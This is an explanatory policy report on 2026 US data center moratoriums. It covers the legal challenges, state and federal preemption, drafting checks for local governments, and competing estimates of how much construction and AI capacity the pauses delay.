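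The moratorium expired before the dispute was over. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reported that another federal hearing was due in early December. On December 3, the city's zoning administrator told the Board of Zoning Appeals that the old rules applied because DC BLOX had filed its applications before the new ones passed. "You can't change the rules midstream," he said, according to *Nashville Zoo-area data center faces setback, but another appeal awaits* (Elliott, 2026). The board found that the company had no vested right (Focal News' *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*, 2026). The company can appeal to a state court. If the board's decision stands, the permanent rules will affect this project more than the moratorium did.

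The Gibraltar and DeKalb suits also involve developers who were already pursuing a project. In Gibraltar, a small city near Detroit, two companies want to build a 100 MW data center at a former steel mill (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). They sued in federal court (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). The DeKalb plaintiff wants $30 million and says the county misled it for several years (WSB-TV, 2026, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*).

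Hawkins County, Tennessee, passed an outright ban. The Beacon Center (2026), the group behind the lawsuit against it, argues that the county had no evidence of harm and did not restrict industries with larger effects on the public. It also argues that the county restricted land use without following the state's zoning procedures. The procedural argument may be stronger, because courts generally uphold a land-use rule if officials could have had a rational reason for it, and they let governments deal with one industry at a time. Developers elsewhere have made similar constitutional claims (Law360, *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*).

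Voter approval doesn't protect a measure from these challenges either. In November, about 80% of voters in Trenton approved a charter amendment that bars data centers above 25 MW. Prologis, which was planning a 250 MW campus there, sued on November 12, saying that the city had already issued permits and that construction was well advanced (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). If that is correct, a court could exempt the campus and leave the limit in place for later projects.

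### State laws that override or protect local rules

A local government has little defense if its state legislature overrides it. West Virginia's legislature did this for "high impact" data centers. Florida's SB 180 limits new local rules more generally, though SB 484 preserves some local authority.

Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to work for data centers because they are so unpopular. Recent bills give this some support. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of 473 data center bills from the 2026 sessions would have introduced or increased incentives, down from 32% of 308 bills in an earlier review. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group. The figures don't show how many bills would override local rules. A count of data center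 bills could also miss a general law like SB 180, so a city attorney should search for bills on permitting deadlines, vested rights and limits on local regulation as well.

San Marcos, Texas, removed data centers from the uses its zoning code allows, and State Senator Paul Bettencourt promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). San Marcos has the zoning power that Hill County lacked, but the state legislature could limit that power when it meets in January 2027.

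### What the federal government can do

A president generally can't cancel local zoning by executive order without authority from Congress. President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permitting concerned federal permits and federal land. A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but a moratorium regulates land use rather than AI systems, so it doesn't fit the task force's purpose well. The same order asked officials for a proposal to preempt state AI laws but told them to exclude state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

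Both orders came before most of the moratoriums, so federal policy could have changed since. The Justice Department has already intervened on a developer's side once, when it tried to end the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines, though that case concerns air permits rather than zoning.

Congress could go further and limit local control over data centers as it did with cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets local governments regulate where towers go but doesn't let them effectively prohibit wireless service. It also requires them to decide applications within a reasonable time and support a refusal with written evidence. A similar law for data centers would make bans and long moratoriums much harder to defend. Before a city passes or extends a moratorium, its attorney should check for new federal bills and orders as well as state ones.

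### A check before the vote

Better drafting won't help if state law doesn't authorize the moratorium. If it does, these four checks cover the rest:

1. Would the findings still make sense if the current applicant withdrew? They should describe the effects of a type of data center, not just one project. Officials should get legal advice before the meeting, since a developer can quote what they say there.

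2. Does the end date match a schedule of work? A pause of more than a year needs a specific explanation, and each extension needs a new one.

3. Can an owner apply for a hardship exemption? Hill County's ordinance had a waiver clause, but RCM complained that it gave no filing requirements, deadlines or standards. A useful clause would say what to submit, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for a decision, and let officials consider money already spent and any grid deadline the owner would miss. It also helps the city in court, because judges usually want an owner to use such a procedure before claiming a taking.

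4. Can the city prove that it is doing the study? Staff should keep dated copies of contracts, data requests, drafts and hearing notices from the first week. The Tahoe agency missed its deadlines, but the trial court found that it had worked in good faith. A city with an empty file would have trouble persuading a judge of the same thing.

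## Measuring whether moratoriums delay construction

A moratorium can hold up in court without delaying any data centers. In October 2026, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that local moratoriums would probably delay three projects, with about 2.3 GW of the roughly 21 GW planned in the areas they cover. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That count isn't limited to moratoriums, so both figures can be right. Statewide freezes could delay far more capacity, but Texas lifted its freeze on environmental permits after eight weeks.

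### How to test the effect on one project

A pause delays a project only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is the site inside the area that the moratorium covers?
2. Does the project still need an approval that the moratorium halts?
3. Will the pause last beyond the date when the developer needs that approval?

Four cases from earlier sections show how a project can pass or fail.

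| Project and moratorium | Inside the area? | Needs a halted approval? | Pause lasts too long? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's turbines in Southaven; Memphis moratorium | No | – | – | None |
| CoreSite's first building; Denver moratorium | Yes | No, it has its permits | – | None |
| RCM Hill's 1,235 MW project; Hill County moratorium | Yes | Yes, by the company's account | No, the county repealed it five weeks before the first grid deadline | Probably none |
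| CoreSite's second and third buildings; Denver moratorium | Yes | Yes | Only if CoreSite wanted permits before May 21, 2027 | Up to a year, or more if the council extends the pause |

The third question is the hardest to answer. It depends on the latest date a data center could be approved and still open on schedule, which may be long after the developer hoped to apply.

Suppose the utility can't supply a site until January 2030 and construction takes two years. To open when the power arrives, the developer needs local approval by January 2028. A moratorium that ends on October 31, 2027, ends two months before that deadline, but if the developer can't apply until then and the review takes six months, approval comes at the end of April 2028, about four months late. If the utility is running six months late, the moratorium doesn't delay the opening. An official who hears that a moratorium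 will delay a project by a year should ask the utility when it expects to connect the site.

### SemiAnalysis's project audits

SemiAnalysis did a similar analysis of the projects in its database. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports the firm's September finding that local restrictions covered roughly 20 GW of planned capacity, of which only 1.5 GW faced delay. Most of the rest either already had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected approval until the pause had expired.

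The October audit estimated that moratoriums had delayed about 11% of the capacity in restricted areas, or 2.3 GW, up from about 7.5% in the earlier estimate. The October figure excludes the Texas permit freeze. One large campus could account for the 0.8 GW increase, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Tom's Hardware reported that most moratoriums "miss the site, the permit, or the timeline." The delayed capacity is about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027.

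Many moratoriums also cover places where developers had planned little. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, June 2026) cites four Indiana counties with moratoriums: Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White. None had any data centers, and the paper identified only early-stage proposals there.

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, could be an important exception. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Existing buildings and many approved projects would presumably be unaffected.

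SemiAnalysis sells data to the technology and energy industries and to investors. Its customers want accurate forecasts, so it has a reason to find real delays. It says it has warned them about many. But it has also argued in public for months that moratoriums don't matter much, so it has a reputation to protect. Only paying subscribers can see the project-level data, so a council can't easily check how the firm classified a particular site.

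Industrial Info Resources, another data seller, reached a similar conclusion about construction as a whole. Its *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the delays, cancellations and moratoriums as real but finds that construction starts are still rising. Starts might have risen even faster without moratoriums, so this finding doesn't rule out an effect.

### Data Center Watch's totals

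Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* describes as an AI intelligence company. The project calls its research objective and nonpartisan, but it sells its full reports and publishes a newsletter on the political risks facing data center projects, so it has some interest in those risks looking large.

The table's figures are for projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. They come from Data Center Watch (*Q2 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*) and, for the latest quarter, TechSpot.

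| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of cancelled or delayed projects more than doubled while their value fell by about 30%. A few huge proposals can dominate a quarter's dollar total, so the number of projects is a better guide to how often opposition succeeds. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* gives a total of $156 billion for 2025, and the second quarter accounts for more than 60% of it.

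TechSpot also reports that the projects disrupted in the second quarter of 2026 made up more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The share among all new data centers may be lower, because a group that studies opposition is more likely to hear about a project once people start fighting it.

"Blocked or delayed" also covers everything from a postponed hearing to an abandoned campus. Counts of canceled projects are much lower. Sightline Climate, a research firm, listed nine cancellations in its database in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

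A third tracker, Relae, found that community pushback stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives the causes:

- Local governments formally denied seven projects.
- Zoning bans stopped four.
- Developers withdrew five.

The 16 projects had an estimated value of $64 billion. On these figures, local governments stopped more data centers by refusing individual projects than through bans, so a council may not need a moratorium to stop a project that requires rezoning.

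### Why the two sets of figures disagree

SemiAnalysis measures capacity in gigawatts, while Data Center Watch adds up announced values in dollars, and the two can't be reliably converted. The Port Washington campus is a $15 billion project with 1.3 GW, or about $11.5 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's proposed data center at Starbase, in south Texas, would cost $24 billion and have a 750 MW power plant, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At those two rates, the $68 billion that opposition disrupted in the second quarter could represent 2 to 6 GW. Some announcements may include the cost of the computers and others only the buildings.

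The two organizations also count different causes. SemiAnalysis's audits cover local moratoriums, while Data Center Watch includes any local opposition that blocks or delays a project. For example, S&P Global reported that QTS gave up its part of a planned 2,100-acre data center development near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia in July, after protests and legal challenges. The withdrawal was a large loss for the industry, but a moratorium didn't cause it.

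Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how much delay other approvals can cause:

1. In March 2026, the state environment department postponed its decision on air permits for the campus's gas turbines from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It cited about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plans to change the application.
2. The State Land Office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land.
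3. Oracle dropped the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead, but these also needed the pipeline.
4. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the pipeline, including possible routes that avoid state land.

Knuhtsen and colleagues pushed back their estimate of when the campus will first have power from 2027 to 2029. They conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can add months to its permits and hearings. An audit of local moratoriums would not include any of that delay.

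The biggest difference is probably in which projects each organization counts. SemiAnalysis leaves out proposals that it considers unlikely to be built on time because they lack financing, equipment or a grid agreement. In April, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, almost five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis classified 311 GW as "phantom" data center demand. A tracker that counts every announced project will record as losses many projects that were never likely to be built.

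A county might refuse to rezone farmland for a 1 GW campus whose developer has no customer and no grid agreement. Data Center Watch could then add more than $10 billion to its total, while SemiAnalysis would add nothing because its forecast never included the campus.

SemiAnalysis's approach is better for estimating how much computing capacity the country will have in 2027, but it is less useful to the people living beside that farmland. If the county had approved the rezoning, the land would have kept its new zoning even if the first developer failed, and the owner could have sold it to a company with money and a customer. Stopping a speculative project can therefore affect the neighbors without changing the national forecast.

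### Projects never proposed, moved elsewhere or planned for 2028

Neither organization can count projects that developers never proposed. In places that passed a moratorium before receiving any proposal, both methods would usually show no delay, even if the moratorium deterred developers. A September briefing from Data Center Watch links to an E&E News story about developers hesitating to build in Florida, which suggests some deterrence but doesn't measure it.

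If a developer leaves one town and builds on time in the next, Data Center Watch could count a blocked project even though the country has lost no capacity, while SemiAnalysis's forecast might not change. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that big technology companies are "routing around the constraints", but they do not say how many projects moved because of a moratorium.

A council could learn more by asking its utility how many large customers inquired about power each month, in its own area and in neighboring ones, during the pause and the year before it. If inquiries fell from 12 to 2 in the town and rose from 10 to 18 next door, most of the lost interest probably moved there. If they fell in both places, something else may be responsible, such as a power shortage or fear of a regional ban.

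It would also help to compare the town with places that considered a moratorium and rejected it, such as Aurora, Colorado, because those places also had enough interest from developers, or enough worry about it, to hold a vote. But each place has only a handful of projects, so one developer's decision could change the result.

Projects planned for 2028 are the most important gap in the current estimates. Barkin and colleagues expect the US to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity that year, and construction hasn't started on most of it. About three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 largest states is already under construction. A moratorium passed in late 2026 will therefore affect few of the 2027 projects but could affect many of those planned for 2028.

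Developing a data center can take more than four years from buying the land to opening. Some effects of the 2026 moratoriums therefore won't show up until 2029 or 2030, so even if an audit in 2027 finds little delay, there could still be more later.

### Statewide freezes in New York, Texas and Oregon

A statewide freeze is harder to avoid than a local pause because developers can't escape it by moving to the next town, and because states control permits that many developers still need after they have their zoning. A campus with a vested right to build may still need an air permit for its generators or a stormwater permit for its construction site. The delay to those projects depends mainly on how long the freeze lasts.

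| State | Start | What the state halted | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | July 14 | Permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | In force for up to a year |
| Texas | August 3 | New grid connections for large data centers, pending an audit | Audit findings due on December 10 |
| Texas | September 21 | Air and stormwater permits | Ended by November 16 |
| Oregon | October 9 | Air and water-discharge permits, in addition to an earlier freeze on state land | Due to end on July 1, 2027 |

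New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium so that the state could write rules to protect ratepayers, the environment and the grid, according to Jackson and Bernard. The moratorium leaves smaller data centers to local governments. By July, fourteen other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centers, S&P Global reported. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed another.

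Maine's LD 307 would have paused data centers above 20 MW while officials studied their effects on the grid and communities, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April, so Maine never had a statewide moratorium, although some lists of state bans may still include it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the bill would hardly have mattered, because SemiAnalysis counted less than 5 MW of planned capacity in Maine. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that a developer planning a data center in the town of Jay cared enough to ask for local letters of support that would give Mills "cover" for the veto. If that project was above the bill's 20 MW threshold, SemiAnalysis must have considered it too uncertain to count.

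The veto also left the decision to towns. On November 3, voters in eight of them approved data center bans, including a permanent one in North Berwick (O'Connor 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). Two legislators who had supported LD 307 said on November 12 that they would propose new regulations in the legislature that took office on December 2 (Butts 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Blocking a statewide pause may therefore leave developers with restrictions that vary from town to town.

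### The Texas freeze and grid audit

Texas's freeze had the largest potential effect. SemiAnalysis expects the state to add about 18 GW of capacity in 2028, close to 30% of US additions that year. Most Texas counties can't pass their own moratoriums, as Hill County found, so the state could halt projects that no local government could.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a grid connection and paused new connections until it was done. The audit would cover up to 300 projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By November, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, was collecting answers about 465 large customers and had received 433.

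Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BNEF had warned the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion. The 49.8 GW figure is more than 20 times SemiAnalysis's estimate for all local moratoriums. It is also nearly three times what SemiAnalysis expects Texas to add in 2028, so it probably includes later or less certain projects. BNEF made this forecast in the first week of the audit, and nobody has yet shown that delays on that scale occurred.

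On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, including those for on-site power plants. This removed an option for developers who had planned to generate their own electricity while waiting to connect to the grid.

*Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found construction permits still going through the state's automated filing system early in the freeze. The state environmental agency then suspended 17 approvals, shut down the system and required paper applications. A city that issues some permits online should check that its system will stop them on the day a moratorium takes effect.

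Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a longer moratorium. On November 13, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. The agency had resumed issuing permits by November 16 (see also Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). One of the first approvals was an air permit for the gas plant at SpaceX's Starbase project. The freeze lasted 56 days, a delay that many multi-year projects could absorb.

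The permits resumed almost a month before ERCOT planned to publish its findings. Public Citizen criticized the permitting agency for issuing them without sharing the results. State utility regulators plan to discuss the audit on December 17. So far, the audit's clearest effects are the pause in permits and a much better list of who wants power. It isn't clear whether the separate pause on grid connections has ended.

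### What the November elections changed for 2028

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms had campaigned for a statewide pause.

Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much of the capacity planned for 2028 was in states where the next governor might support a pause. In the 10 states they looked at, nine of the 20 nominees for governor wanted to pause new construction, with about equal numbers from each party. The other 11 wanted to set conditions on it instead.

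| Election outcome | 2028 capacity in states whose governor supports a pause |
|---|---|
| The candidate more open to a pause wins everywhere | About 30 GW |
| The less restrictive candidate wins everywhere | 5.7 GW, mainly in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees supported a pause |

Adding Texas's roughly 18 GW to the 5.7 GW gives about 24 GW, which is close to the higher figure even before counting Georgia. This is the capacity that a pause could delay, and the amount actually delayed will depend on which permits each project still needs. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reports that technology analysts expect the Democratic victories to slow development.

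Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the state's utility commission and environmental agency. She has said her moratorium would cover "any new permits" and last until the legislature passes protections for communities. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, and laws passed then generally won't take effect until September 1.

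A new freeze that began on her first day would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, or more than seven if it continued until the new laws took effect. Developers have about nine weeks to get permits between the end of Abbott's freeze and her inauguration. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen wrote that a rush of approvals in that period would probably make Democrats push her to be stricter.

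A freeze that long isn't certain. Since the election, Hinojosa has tried to reassure businesses, telling CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, only the way they are taking advantage of Texas. A special session could also produce new laws sooner.

Texas could also make development more expensive, without stopping it, by repealing its sales tax exemption for data centers. A repeal bill has the support of 23 senators from both parties. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that the exemption will cost the state $3.3 billion.

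Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions on construction than about a pause. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change the cooling system or sign a community agreement, and then build. For a local government, a moratorium that delays nothing may still succeed if the rules written during it make later projects quieter or protect the water supply. Counting delayed gigawatts wouldn't measure those benefits.

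### Whether local pauses affect AI development

There is no good evidence that local moratoriums have slowed AI development, and nobody appears to have measured the effect directly. The moratoriums might delay 2.3 GW of capacity, which is less than 5% of the more than 50 GW that SemiAnalysis expects data centers worldwide to add in 2027.

In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) identify 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, that are due to open in 2027 and are mostly more than half finished. They expect the extra computing power to make AI cheaper and speed up progress, and they think memory and processor chips could replace data centers as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

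How much a delayed building affects the total amount of computing depends on whether chips or finished buildings are in shorter supply. If chips are scarce, a company whose data center opens late can install them somewhere else, and the total barely changes. If finished buildings are scarce, the chips sit in storage.

The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) quotes Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, who warns that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few places to run them. Almost half of the US data center pipeline belongs to first-time developers, who may not deliver what they promised. The article also attributes delays to shortages of workers and gas turbines, grid limits, slow permits and community opposition. Local moratoriums are only part of that opposition.

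A long freeze in a state as large as Texas could more plausibly slow AI development, but the effect would depend on whether companies could find power and approved sites in other states or abroad before their Texas projects restarted.
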